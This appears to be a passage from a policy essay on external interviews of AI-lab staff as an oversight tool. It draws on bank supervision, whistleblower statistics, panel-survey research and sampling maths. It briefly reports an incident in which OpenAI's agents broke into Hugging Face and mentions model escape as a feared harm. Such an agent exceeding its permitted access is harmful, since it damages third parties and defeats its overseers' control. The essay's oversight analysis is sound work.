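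People inside the programme are also cautious about it. Nuijts told FINSIA that it was not a panacea and had to work alongside other supervisory measures. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, sees a strong link between governance and culture but is wary of concentrating too much on culture. He argues that behaviour is what matters in the end, and that governance affects it. An interviewer at an AI lab can easily apply this by asking about events that other people can confirm, such as "What happened the last time someone asked for a launch to wait?", instead of inviting opinions with "Is there a good safety culture here?"

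### Whether closer supervision changes banks

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. A useful study needs banks that get more attention for some reason other than their condition.

The Federal Reserve supervises banks through regional districts, and the largest banks in a district get more of the supervisors' time, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top of one district by size might rank much lower in another. The economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser used these differences to study the effect of supervision, matching top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had less volatile results and were less sensitive to industry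 downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This is good evidence that supervisory attention reduces risk, at little apparent cost to the banks. But attention includes reading files, testing loans and issuing findings as well as talking to staff, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. These supervisors can also impose penalties, so outsiders who can only ask questions might have a smaller effect.

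Ratings are a poorer guide, because they can change when the rating system does. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of American banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in the Federal Reserve's latest report, a sharp increase from 2024. The Federal Reserve had revised its rating system in the meantime. Some banks may also have improved, but we can't tell from the ratings how many did. If an interview programme scores labs and changes its criteria, it should also score them on the old criteria for at least one more round.

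### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have recently moved away from the kind of finding that interviews tend to produce. In March 2025 the OCC removed references to reputation risk from its handbooks. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed a narrower standard for findings, and they adopted the final rule on August 27, 2026, effective November 2. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but introduced similar standards through guidance, as Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains.

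| Finding | When examiners may use it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | The practice is imprudent and is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk, or has already done the bank such harm | Formal enforcement, such as a cease-and-desist order |
| Matter Requiring Attention | The practice is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to do harm of that kind, or has already harmed the bank; or the bank has broken a banking law | The bank must correct it, examiners check the correction, and the board is told |
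| Supervisory observation | There is a weakness below that standard | The bank can decide for itself what to do |

Crowell expects most findings to become observations. Examiners cannot escalate an observation merely because the bank ignored it, but they may still consider it in a rating. The OCC's new manual also requires examiners to close an MRA once they have validated the bank's correction, without waiting to see whether it lasts. Examinations are also becoming less frequent for some small banks. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that as many as 188 community banks may qualify for the 18-month cycle under a September 2026 measure.

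The Federal Register (2026) summarises the 36 comments the agencies received on the proposal, alongside the final rule. Supporters complained that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents said the proposal would make it harder for examiners to identify risks early, and some argued that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble. The agencies answered that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match their own supervisory experience. Outsiders can hardly check that experience because examination records are secret.

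DNB drew the opposite lesson from 2008, that problems show up in behaviour before they show up in the figures. The disagreement is partly about whether banks with weak procedures later lose more money than similar banks without them. The regulators have decades of findings and losses they could use to answer this, and it would be useful if they published the comparison. The answer matters for AI labs because bypassed rules, pressure to ship and abandoned objections are all weaknesses of process. A bank examiner who heard about such weaknesses would now often have to record them as observations, unless they broke a law or threatened material financial harm.

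The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) also requires examiners to base these findings on objective facts and sound reasoning, and to share the basis with the bank. This is fair to the bank, which needs to know the basis for a finding to respond to it. But if the basis is what one employee said, sharing it may expose that employee. Examiners can avoid this by finding the same fact in the records and citing those.

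### What carries over to AI labs

Most of the procedure needs no adaptation for AI labs. Interviewers can read the documents first, speak to people at several levels, test the answers against records, and show the lab their preliminary findings before finalizing them. They can write down who has promised to fix what by when, and ask about it in the next round. They can also be as honest with informants as the OCC is, and explain before an interview how a promise of confidentiality might fail.

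Bank examiners have a legal power to insist on cooperation that voluntary interviewers at an AI lab lack. Managers who obstruct a bank examination risk prosecution, whereas METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could drop a planned check midway. Examiners also give banks ratings that affect what a bank may do and how often examiners return, so managers have reason to cooperate even when they would rather not. A voluntary interview programme has to rely on publicity, contracts or the lab's own interest in being believed. These may be enough to secure cooperation from a lab that expects a good report, but they are weakest at the labs where interviews are most needed.

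AI labs also lack an established body of practice for deciding how many days of testing a new model needs or how much unsupervised work its agents may do. In banking, the phrase "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" is vague, but American regulators and courts have been applying it since the 1960s, and examiners can compare thousands of similar institutions. An interviewer can still compare a lab with its own published promises, with what other labs do, or with what its staff thought was prudent before the deadline approached. Only staff can provide that last comparison, and it works better if the interviewer asked them before the deadline.

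Bank examiners also have about a century of data on losses from bank failures. When an examiner warns that a bank is lending too much to one industry, both sides know of banks that did so and what happened to them. There is no comparable record for the AI harms that most worry interviewers, such as a model escaping its developer's control. A lab can therefore dismiss a process weakness as harmless more easily than a bank can, and the interviewer will have less evidence to reply with. Data on near misses could fill part of the gap. If interviewers asked in every round about controls that failed without causing damage, and recorded the answers in the same way at every lab, after some years they would have data on which weaknesses tend to come before serious incidents.

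## What whistleblower data show about who speaks

Many regulators and companies run channels where people can report problems on their own initiative. These channels receive millions of reports a year, while outsiders have interviewed AI lab staff only a few times, so the channels' records are the best available evidence on who speaks up unasked and who probably does not.

### Tips to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected when their information leads to an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them (44%). The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

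The raw count is therefore a poor measure of misconduct. The SEC's list of common topics, led by market manipulation (28%) and fraudulent investment offerings (27%), may also partly reflect what those two people write about. An interview programme avoids this problem by interviewing each person once per round. The SEC also accepts tips from anybody, including investors and competitors, and does not report how many came from employees. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the agency received a record 53,753 complaints and referrals of all kinds that year, nearly 19% more than the year before.

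Few whistleblowers receive money. In fiscal 2025, the SEC paid more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275, often because the information was not original or investigators had never used it. The total paid varies much more from year to year than the number of recipients. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists over $255 million for 47 people, and Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the latest year.

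The SEC pays awards only to people who send it information before it, or one of certain other bodies, has asked about the subject. This gives employees a reason to report early, but it offers no reward to someone who would answer a direct question and would never write to a regulator. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had unreasonably delayed reporting, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

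A good tip often leads to a series of conversations. In one case, a group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million after meeting many times with investigators, who relied heavily on their leads. In another, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, named the key witnesses and documents, and helped investigators draft narrower requests. Interviewers would want the same help from lab staff, but could ask for it without waiting for a tip.

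### Company hotlines

Hotlines inside companies receive many more reports than regulators do. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, collects data from its customers each year. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest rate so far. At that rate, a lab with 1,500 staff would receive about 25 reports a year, but the figure depends on the comparison group.

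| Organisations in the NAVEX data | Median reports per 100 employees | Reports a year at a lab of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.65 | 25 |
| Those that count only web and telephone reports | 1.06 | 16 |
| Those that also count emails, conversations and other reports | 2.36 | 35 |
| Those with fewer than 2,500 employees | 3.27 | 49 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high because NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year. A company of 50,000 can be included even with a very low rate, but a company of 1,500 needs at least 0.67 reports per 100 employees, so the data omit small companies with low reporting rates.

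If a lab received 25 reports a year, most would have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Nearly half of all reports in the NAVEX data concern workplace conduct, such as discrimination, harassment and incivility. The category closest to a worry about an unsafe model is product quality and safety, which accounts for 0.69% of reports. With the same mix, the lab would receive one of these about every six years. A lab's mix would surely be different, since retailers, hospitals and financial firms are the largest groups among NAVEX's customers. Still, a board with a busy hotline should ask what the reports are about.

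It is also hard to tell whether a high reporting rate is good or bad news. If a lab receives ten reports about bypassed safety rules, that could mean 20 people knew of a problem and half of them reported it, or that 200 knew and only one in twenty did. The Australian corporate regulator ASIC (2025) found that companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally had more disclosures per 100 employees, which suggests that willingness to report accounts for much of the difference. If so, a lab that improves its hotline may look worse for a year or two. ASIC also found that 58% of companies had not asked their employees for feedback on the whistleblowing programme or the speak-up culture in the past year, so most companies had little besides disclosure numbers to judge their programmes by.

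Hotline data are more informative about the conditions under which people speak. At the median organisation in the NAVEX data, 55% of reporters withheld their names. A second hotline provider, Safecall (2026), reports 56%. Anonymity makes follow-up harder, because an investigator can ask an anonymous reporter further questions only if that person returns to the system, and at the median organisation only 31% do. This may be one reason companies fully or partly substantiate about half of named reports but only about a third of anonymous ones. The median for all reports is 44%.

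Companies substantiate 39% of web reports and 33% of telephone reports, but 60% of reports made in other ways, mostly in person. Only 3% of this last group are anonymous. This is encouraging for interviews, since an interviewer can ask for dates, names and documents on the spot. But people with strong evidence are probably also more willing to report in person, so conversation may explain only part of the difference.

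People who use hotlines typically report an incident eight days after it happens, or about two weeks after for accounting problems. An interviewer who arrives three months after an incident will therefore mostly add information from people who had time to report it but did not.

### How often reporters suffer retaliation

Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason to keep quiet, but there is no good estimate of how often retaliation happens. In 2025, retaliation complaints made up 1.2% of the reports in the NAVEX data, and companies substantiated 16% of those they finished investigating. That is at most about one substantiated case for every 500 reports of any kind.

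The true rate of retaliation is almost certainly higher. An employee punished for using the hotline is counted only if they use it again, and the employer then investigates itself. Motive is also hard to prove, because a manager who leaves a critic off an important project can usually give another reason. NAVEX warns that a low number of retaliation complaints does not necessarily mean low risk.

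Accounts from whistleblowers have the opposite bias. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, says in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, that there is very little data on retaliation. His group learns about it mostly from public cases and from organisations that support whistleblowers. An engineer whose report was handled well has no reason to contact a support organisation or a journalist. Koch says some companies do handle internal reports well, but a sample drawn from these sources will contain few of their employees.

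Self-reported retaliation rates also depend on people knowing why something happened to them. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the safety testing inadequate. He took his concerns to OpenAI's board and says the company dismissed him from the testing programme for doing so. This would count as retaliation in a survey on his word alone, although OpenAI might give a different reason. Slower penalties are even harder to count. One respondent to an AIWI survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. An employee who misses a promotion two years after a complaint may wrongly blame the complaint, or may not suspect it when it was the cause.

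A better method would be to follow everyone who reported a concern and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues who did not. Labs already hold the necessary personnel records. An interview programme could do something similar by asking interviewees in later rounds whether their position at the lab has changed. If people who spoke frankly in the first round leave unusually often, the interviewers should find out why before they promise anyone else protection.

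### What AI lab staff say about speaking up

AIWI surveyed employees of frontier labs in 2025. It made a separate survey link for each company and distributed the links directly and through its network, without collecting names. Later it added a public call for responses. Koch gave early results while the survey was still open:

- 55% worked at a company that claims to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it;
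- about half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk;
- more than 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers;
- none were confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

A unanimous answer deserves more weight when more people gave it. Recruitment probably also affected the results, though not all in the same direction. People in a whistleblowing charity's network are likely to know more about reporting channels than their colleagues, so awareness across a whole lab may be even lower than the survey found. They may also be more worried, in which case the survey overstates distrust.

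The low awareness is plausible because the labs had done little to publicise their policies. When AIWI launched a campaign on the subject in 2025, five of the six companies it addressed had not published theirs, according to its post *Call on AI Companies*. OpenAI had published its policy after public pressure over its non-disparagement clauses. Employees can ask for an unpublished policy, but asking may attract attention. One insider told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

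Staff who do find the policy may still have reason to hesitate. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf. It also says that Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy. Written protections can look good. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policy explicitly protects people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. The many employees who doubt their own judgement would benefit from that clause only if they had read it.

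AIWI has since designed a new survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core questions take five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not rank the companies, which removes one reason for staff to make their employer look better or worse than it is.

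An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying respondents. AIWI relies partly on recruitment, since someone who arrives through a link sent to one lab's staff is more likely to work there. It also asks simple questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and looks for odd patterns in how respondents fill out the form. These checks should stop casual pranksters, but a recent former employee could pass all of them.

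They also create a small trust problem. AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but its list of checks includes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. These may be different kinds of metadata, such as network addresses and the order in which someone answers, but a security engineer might still notice the discrepancy and decide not to take part. An interview programme should have a similarly suspicious reader check its promises before staff see them.

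### Whether silent people would answer if asked

To send a tip, an employee has to know where to send it, decide that the matter is serious enough, expect somebody to act, and accept the risk. In AIWI's early results, 45% knew about their company's policy and about half trusted their own judgement. If the two were independent, fewer than a quarter of staff would meet both conditions, even before accounting for fear. The calculation is rough, because an employee can tell a manager without having read any policy. But it suggests that a lab's hotline could go unused even if its staff weren't afraid to report.

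An interviewer removes the first obstacle by coming to the employee. The second shrinks because the employee can describe an odd test result and let the interviewer judge whether it matters. Interviewers may also hear about problems earlier than a regulator would. Koch recalls SEC statistics showing that more than 70% of the people who go to the agency had first raised their concern inside the company. An interviewer who visited between the two reports could have asked how the company had responded.

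These advantages depend on the interviewers choosing whom to see. If they pick names from the staff list, they reach people who would never volunteer, and they know how many people they asked. METR gave up part of this advantage when it openly called for volunteers at Anthropic in 2025. Interviewers who choose many staff also draw little attention to any one of them, as resident bank examiners do in their everyday conversations. Koch thinks only a few thousand people worldwide are positioned to see the most serious problems at AI companies, so interviewers could realistically speak to a large share of them.

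But people who are too afraid to send a tip may also be too afraid to answer a question. More than half of hotline reporters withhold their names, and a live interviewer cannot offer them anonymity. An outsider may seem safer than the company's own hotline, but some of these people would probably withhold in an interview what they would have typed into a web form. A false answer can also do more damage than silence. If employees tell an interviewer that there are no problems when there are, the findings will be falsely reassuring, and a regulator who reads that none of thirty staff raised a concern may relax more than one who hears only that the hotline received few or no tips.

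The strength of this objection depends on why people stay silent. Asking should help a good deal with those who do not know the channels or doubt their own judgement, and AIWI's results suggest there are many of them. It will help frightened people only if they believe the interviewer's promise of confidentiality, and perhaps only if the law gives them some protection when that promise is broken. The AIWI figures do not separate these groups.

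A programme could estimate how much fear affects answers by asking two random groups of staff the same question, one in an anonymous survey and the other in interviews. Suppose 10% of the survey group report that their team has bypassed a safety rule, but only 3% of the interview group do. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the most likely explanation is that most people who know about a bypassed rule are unwilling to say so to someone who knows their name. The interviewers would then know roughly how far to trust a "no". They should also keep an anonymous channel open between rounds for people who will never report a problem in person.

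## Whom to interview and how often

Interviewers can reach people who would never send a tip, but only if those people are on the interview list. How the list is chosen affects both how likely interviewers are to find a problem and what colleagues can infer about anyone they see going into an interview.

| Who is on the list | Main advantage | Main weakness | What colleagues can infer about an interviewee |
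|---|---|---|---|
| People the lab picks | The lab knows who worked on what | It can leave out its critics | Management trusts this person |
| People the interviewer picks | The interviewer can follow a lead | Nobody may mention the right person | The interviewer thinks this person knows something |
| A random sample | The results hold for the whole staff | Many interviewees will know little | Nothing |
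| People in certain roles | They are more likely to know of a problem | Problems elsewhere go unnoticed | Only what the person's job is |
| Everyone | Nobody is missing | It takes the most time | Nothing |

### Who draws up the list

A lab can also influence the selection by choosing whom to question again after the first answers are in. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue in its February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic then messaged those five to clarify their answers. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR had no reason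 to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. A reassuring answer can rest on a misunderstanding just as easily as a worrying one, so whoever follows up should also question a few of the people whose first answers were reassuring.

Interviewers who choose whom to interview avoid this problem, and they can ask each person who else to see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look “Under the Hood”*, reports that the team has company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Letting evaluators choose is a good way to pursue a lead. But people who sit near them, enjoy talking or come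 recommended will be over-represented, and the evaluators cannot tell how many employees share a view they heard from four people.

A random sample allows that kind of estimate and also protects employees who ask to speak. If three employees ask and interviewers see only those three, anyone who notices the meetings knows that all three had something to say. If interviewers also see 60 people drawn at random, and the lab never learns who was drawn, an observer who sees one of the 63 go in should put the chance that this person asked for the meeting at about 5%. The protection fails if only people who reported a problem get a second interview, so interviewers should call back some of the others too. In a small team, the content of an answer may still reveal who gave it, however the interviewers chose people.

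### The chance of finding a problem

Suppose that *k* of a lab's *N* employees know of a problem and interviewers draw *n* employees at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one person who knows is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss everyone who knows. Animal-health researchers have the same problem when they test part of a shipment for disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* uses this distribution for a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected.

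At a lab with 1,000 staff, ten of whom know of a problem, a sample of 60 has about a 46% chance of including at least one of the ten. That person must then also speak. The candour rate does the same work here as the sensitivity of a veterinary test, which is the probability that an infected animal tests positive. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, a guide to showing that livestock are free of a disease, give a formula that includes it. With a candour rate *c*, the chance that somebody reports the problem is approximately

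1 − (1 − *ck*/*N*)ⁿ

because each interview has a *k*/*N* chance of reaching somebody who knows and a chance *c* that this person says so. If *c* is one half, the 46% falls to about 26%. Four independent rounds, each with a new random sample, raise it to about 70%.

The chance of finding a problem depends heavily on *k*, the number of staff who know about it, which nobody knows in advance. If 100 people know, a single round has about a 95% chance of finding the problem. If only three know, four rounds have about a 31% chance. Random interviews are therefore good at uncovering what many people know but keep to themselves, such as a rule that half the engineers bypass, and poor at uncovering a secret among a few executives. Meletis and colleagues list four things to define before testing begins: what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, which period it covers, and the lowest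 prevalence the tests should be able to detect. Publishing the same four items for an interview programme would make the limits of its findings much clearer.

The calculation also assumes that people decide separately whether to talk, but their decisions may be linked. A manager might tell everyone involved that the matter is under legal review, or they might all fear the same person. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone who knows stays silent in every round, and otherwise everyone speaks. The average candour rate is still one half, but the chance of finding the problem in four rounds is now only about 46%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many rounds are held.

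| Design, if ten of 1,000 staff know | People decide separately | Even chance of shared silence |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 60 | 26% | 23% |
| Four rounds with the same 60 people | 44% | 23% |
| Four rounds, each with 20 returning and 40 new people | 64% | 42% |
| Four rounds, each with a new sample of 60 | 70% | 46% |
| Everyone, once | over 99% | 50% |

Interviewing more people helps when some individuals are reluctant to talk, but it does little when the whole group stays silent. The programme then needs to interview people outside the group's influence, such as former employees, or use evidence that does not depend on anyone talking, such as logs.

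### What silence proves

A regulator can work out how reassuring it is when nobody reports a problem in four rounds by imagining 1,000 labs like the one in the example, 200 of which have a problem (a prior probability of 20%). The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms. Meletis and colleagues explain that this assumption is usual in disease surveillance because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or refute it. Interviewers could do much the same by checking reports against records.

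All 800 labs without a problem will then produce four silent rounds. If people decide separately whether to talk, about 59 of the 200 labs with a problem will also stay silent. About 59 of the 859 silent labs then have a problem, so the probability of a problem has fallen from 20% to about 7%. If there is instead an even chance that all the staff at a lab with a problem keep silent together, about 108 of the 200 stay silent, and the probability falls only to about 12%. More silent rounds could never lower it below 11%, because staff at 100 of the labs would never talk.

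These figures assume that the problem either existed from the start or never will. Disease models also allow for new infections between tests, and a lab that releases a new model every few months surely needs the same allowance. If there is a 5% chance that a new problem arises between one round and the next, and again ten people know of it, four silent rounds leave the probability of a problem at about 15% instead of 7%, even if people decide separately. Further silent rounds of the same size hardly lower it, because each one barely offsets the new risk. A regulator should therefore treat a clean record as evidence about the recent past and expect it to go out of date quickly.

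### Teams and roles

Interviewing whole teams keeps colleagues from telling which member said what, but each interview adds less information because people on a team tend to know the same things. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns that formulas which assume independence do not suit animals that live in herds and pens, and gives a correction called the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. If interviewers speak to all ten members of each team and teammates all give the same answer, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 10, so 60 interviews provide only as much information as six independent ones.

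Interviewing whole teams can greatly reduce the chance of reaching someone who knows about a problem. If a lab has 100 teams of ten, and the ten people who know are all on one team, interviewing six whole teams has a 6% chance of reaching any of them, while interviewing sixty people chosen at random from across the company has a 46% chance. It is usually better to speak to a few people on many teams, and to interview a whole team only when it is small and its work is important.

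Interviews could concentrate on staff who work on safety, security and model training, since they are more likely to know about a problem, just as disease surveillance concentrates on the animals most likely to carry an infection. Safety staff know which tests ended early, security staff know who has exemptions from access rules, and training staff know what a model learned to avoid writing down. Suppose that 200 of the lab's 1,000 staff do such work, and that all ten people who know about a problem are among them. Drawing all 60 interviewees from this group, rather than from the whole staff, raises the chance of a report in one round from 26% to about 80%. If the ten work elsewhere, the chance falls to zero. Interviewing 40 people from the group and 20 from outside it gives about a 65% chance if the ten are in the group and 12% if they are not.

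Most programmes should probably choose a compromise like this, because outsiders will usually, but not always, be right about where problems are likely to arise. Security engineers will then be over-represented, so the interviewers have to weight the answers before estimating what share of the whole staff holds a view.

Interviewers can easily overlook contractors, who may not appear on the staff list. A lab may use them to test models, label data or maintain its systems, so they can see failures that few employees see. A lab can also end a contract without giving a reason, which makes retaliation harder to prove than when it dismisses an employee. For example, one outside tester says OpenAI removed him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he went to the board. Interviewers should ask the lab for a list of everyone with access to its unreleased models, whoever employs them, and draw the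 sample from it.

### People who leave

Former staff no longer fear losing their job or a promotion, though they may still own shares in the company or need a reference. They can also be easier to reach. At least four of the 25 participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* had left a frontier company, and the interviewers could speak to them without asking their former employers.

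The simplest arrangement is to offer every leaver an interview with the outside programme within a few weeks of departure, separate from any exit interview the company holds. If the offer is routine, accepting it does not suggest a grievance. Suppose 15% of staff leave in a year and ten people know of a problem. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of the ten leaves that year, and a 54% chance that at least one leaves and reports the problem if the candour rate stays at one half. This is no better than interviewing 150 randomly chosen employees. Exit interviews do better only if leavers are franker or better informed than the people who stay, which seems likely, though a programme should check. If leavers' candour rate were 0.8, the chance of a report would rise from 54% to about 72%. Leavers are also the most likely to break a shared silence, because the colleagues and managers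 who maintained it have less influence over them.

The drawback of interviewing former staff is that they differ from those who stay. Someone who resigned in anger may exaggerate, and someone who joined a competitor may have a reason to make the old employer look careless. Their knowledge also goes out of date. An interviewer can deal with most of these problems by asking former staff for specific events and documents, then asking a random sample of current staff about the same subject without saying where the question came from.

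### The same people or new ones

The table of designs shows why a programme should not keep interviewing the same 60 people. If none of them knows of a problem, interviewing them again won't reveal it unless one of them has since learned of it. But repeat interviews have advantages that the calculation leaves out. If 30% of one sample report pressure to ship and 40% of a different sample do later, the difference may be due to chance in who was sampled. If the same people's answers change, something has probably changed for them. They may also speak more frankly once they see that the interviewer kept the promise made at the first interview.

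Survey researchers call a group that answers repeatedly a panel. Members drop out, often for reasons connected with the subject of the survey. Those who stay may start to answer or behave differently because of earlier rounds, which is known as panel conditioning. On sensitive questions, some people might relax and become more honest, while others might regret an admission and take it back.

Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, combined 154 comparisons from 19 reports of how experienced and new respondents answered sensitive questions at the same time. For both attitudes and behaviour, the average differences were very small and not statistically significant. The effect of earlier participation was no stronger after more interviews, and it was weaker when the gap between interviews was longer. However, about half of the comparisons involved people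 who had answered only once before, and a few studies found medium or strong effects in both directions.

Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) tested much more frequent questioning in a large German experiment, described in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*. They invited 5,598 members of an online panel to weekly surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic for 16 weeks, and left 799 others on the usual schedule of one survey every two months. The extra surveys had only minor effects on later answers, and only on pandemic-related questions. In three of the ten regular surveys held during and after the experiment, people in the weekly group were less likely to take part than the others. Participation in the regular surveys also generally declined over time.

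Cornesse and colleagues also describe earlier studies that disagree about how repeated questions affect answers on sensitive behaviour. In one, repeated questions about drunk driving and minor theft made people more likely to admit to them, but only when the two surveys were a month apart rather than a year. In another, earlier questions about alcohol, tobacco and drugs made people less likely to report using them, even a year later. A third study found that unemployed people in an employment survey actually joined more government job programmes, which the researchers confirmed in official records. If interviewers ask every three months whether anyone bypasses the approval rule for AI agents, some engineers may stop bypassing it. That would make the lab safer, but the interviewees would no longer represent their colleagues.

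This research is reassuring about quarterly interviews but not conclusive. Its respondents mostly risked embarrassment, whereas lab staff may risk their careers. Lab staff also talk to one another, so one broken promise could silence people who had been frank for two years. And Burgard and colleagues did not examine people who learn to answer "no" because "yes" leads to more questions. A busy engineer could easily be tempted to do this if the last "yes" added half an hour to an interview.

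Mixing returning and new interviewees deals with most of these problems. With 20 returning and 40 new people in each round, the chance of finding the problem in the example falls only from 70% to 64%, and the programme can follow individuals over time. It can also test for conditioning at its own lab by comparing the two groups' answers in each round. When a returning member leaves the company, the interviewers should hold an exit interview and choose a replacement at random. Otherwise the returning group will gradually be left with only people who are content to stay.

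### When to hold a round

Interviewers can schedule interviews at regular intervals, around a lab's releases or after its accidents. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes work timed in each of these ways. In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and its president gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's regular risk reports. It published its review of the February report on May 8, and its reviews of the August report on October 20 and November 5. Interviewers who waited that long would be asking staff to recall arguments from two or three months earlier.

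Pressure to ship is greatest just before a release, so a few interviews in the following week could show what staff postponed while they still remember it. But a programme that interviews staff only around releases will miss much of what happens in between. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Tying interviews to releases also lets a lab control when they happen if it sets the release dates.

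METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for periodic assessments as part of its broader work. After a pilot with four companies in early 2026, METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. In the pilot, companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. This may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but in a recurring programme it would let a lab quietly skip the round after a bad year. Publishing the dates of all rounds in advance would at least make the gap visible.

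For problems that few people know about, the total number of interviews matters more than how often rounds are held. In the example with ten people who know and a candour rate of one half, interviewing a new sample of 60 every three months finds a lasting problem after roughly ten months on average, and interviewing 120 every six months takes about as long. Frequent rounds are clearly faster when many people know. If 100 people know, the quarterly interviews find the problem in less than two months on average, while a single round of 240 each year takes about six months.

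After an incident, interviewers should speak to the people involved within days, before they have read the company's account and adjusted their memories to it. These people cannot be chosen at random, and everyone will know why the interviews are happening, so interviewees are less protected than in an ordinary round. Adding a few people from unrelated teams would restore some of that protection and show whether the failure was limited to one team.

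### What it costs in time

The longest interviews in the 2025 study of AI researchers lasted an hour. At that length, four rounds of 60 interviews would take 240 staff hours a year, an average of less than 15 minutes per employee at a lab of 1,000. Interviewing all 1,000 every quarter would take 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. A frontier lab could easily spare the time for either, although its most sought-after people would be needed more often than average.

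Interviewers' time is scarcer. If each interview takes a full day of preparation, notes and checks, 240 interviews a year would need slightly more than one full-time interviewer, and quarterly interviews with everyone at a lab with 1,000 staff would need about 18. METR's team at Anthropic in 2026 spent the equivalent of about 27 working weeks on an assessment that included some 15 interviews, though most of that time was probably spent on data work. At a lab with 1,000 staff, interviewing 15 people at random would have about a 7% chance of revealing a problem that ten people knew about and five of them would mention if interviewed.

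Meletis and colleagues describe how to choose a level of surveillance by adding the cost of testing to the expected cost of missing an infection and picking the programme with the lowest total. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a missed warning at an AI lab. But in the example, doubling a round from 60 interviews to 120 raises the chance of a report from 26% to about 46% and takes another 60 hours of staff time. The extra interviews would be worthwhile even if the warning they might catch were not very serious.

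## How the questions are asked

Whether an engineer tells an interviewer about a skipped test can depend on where they meet, who is listening, what the interviewer promises and how the question is worded. A staff survey that Anthropic ran in early 2026 shows how much wording can matter.

### Place, company and recording

The most convenient place for an interview is a meeting room at the lab, but colleagues can see who goes in, and the booking may leave a record. With a video call, nobody sees the employee enter a room, but if the call is on a company laptop, the lab may be able to see whom they called and for how long. Under one proposal for verifying AI treaties, inspectors would interview staff in neutral settings, and a rented office near the lab would do. Since an absence during the working day can also attract attention, interviewers should offer everyone the same choice of places and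 times, and keep each person's choice confidential.

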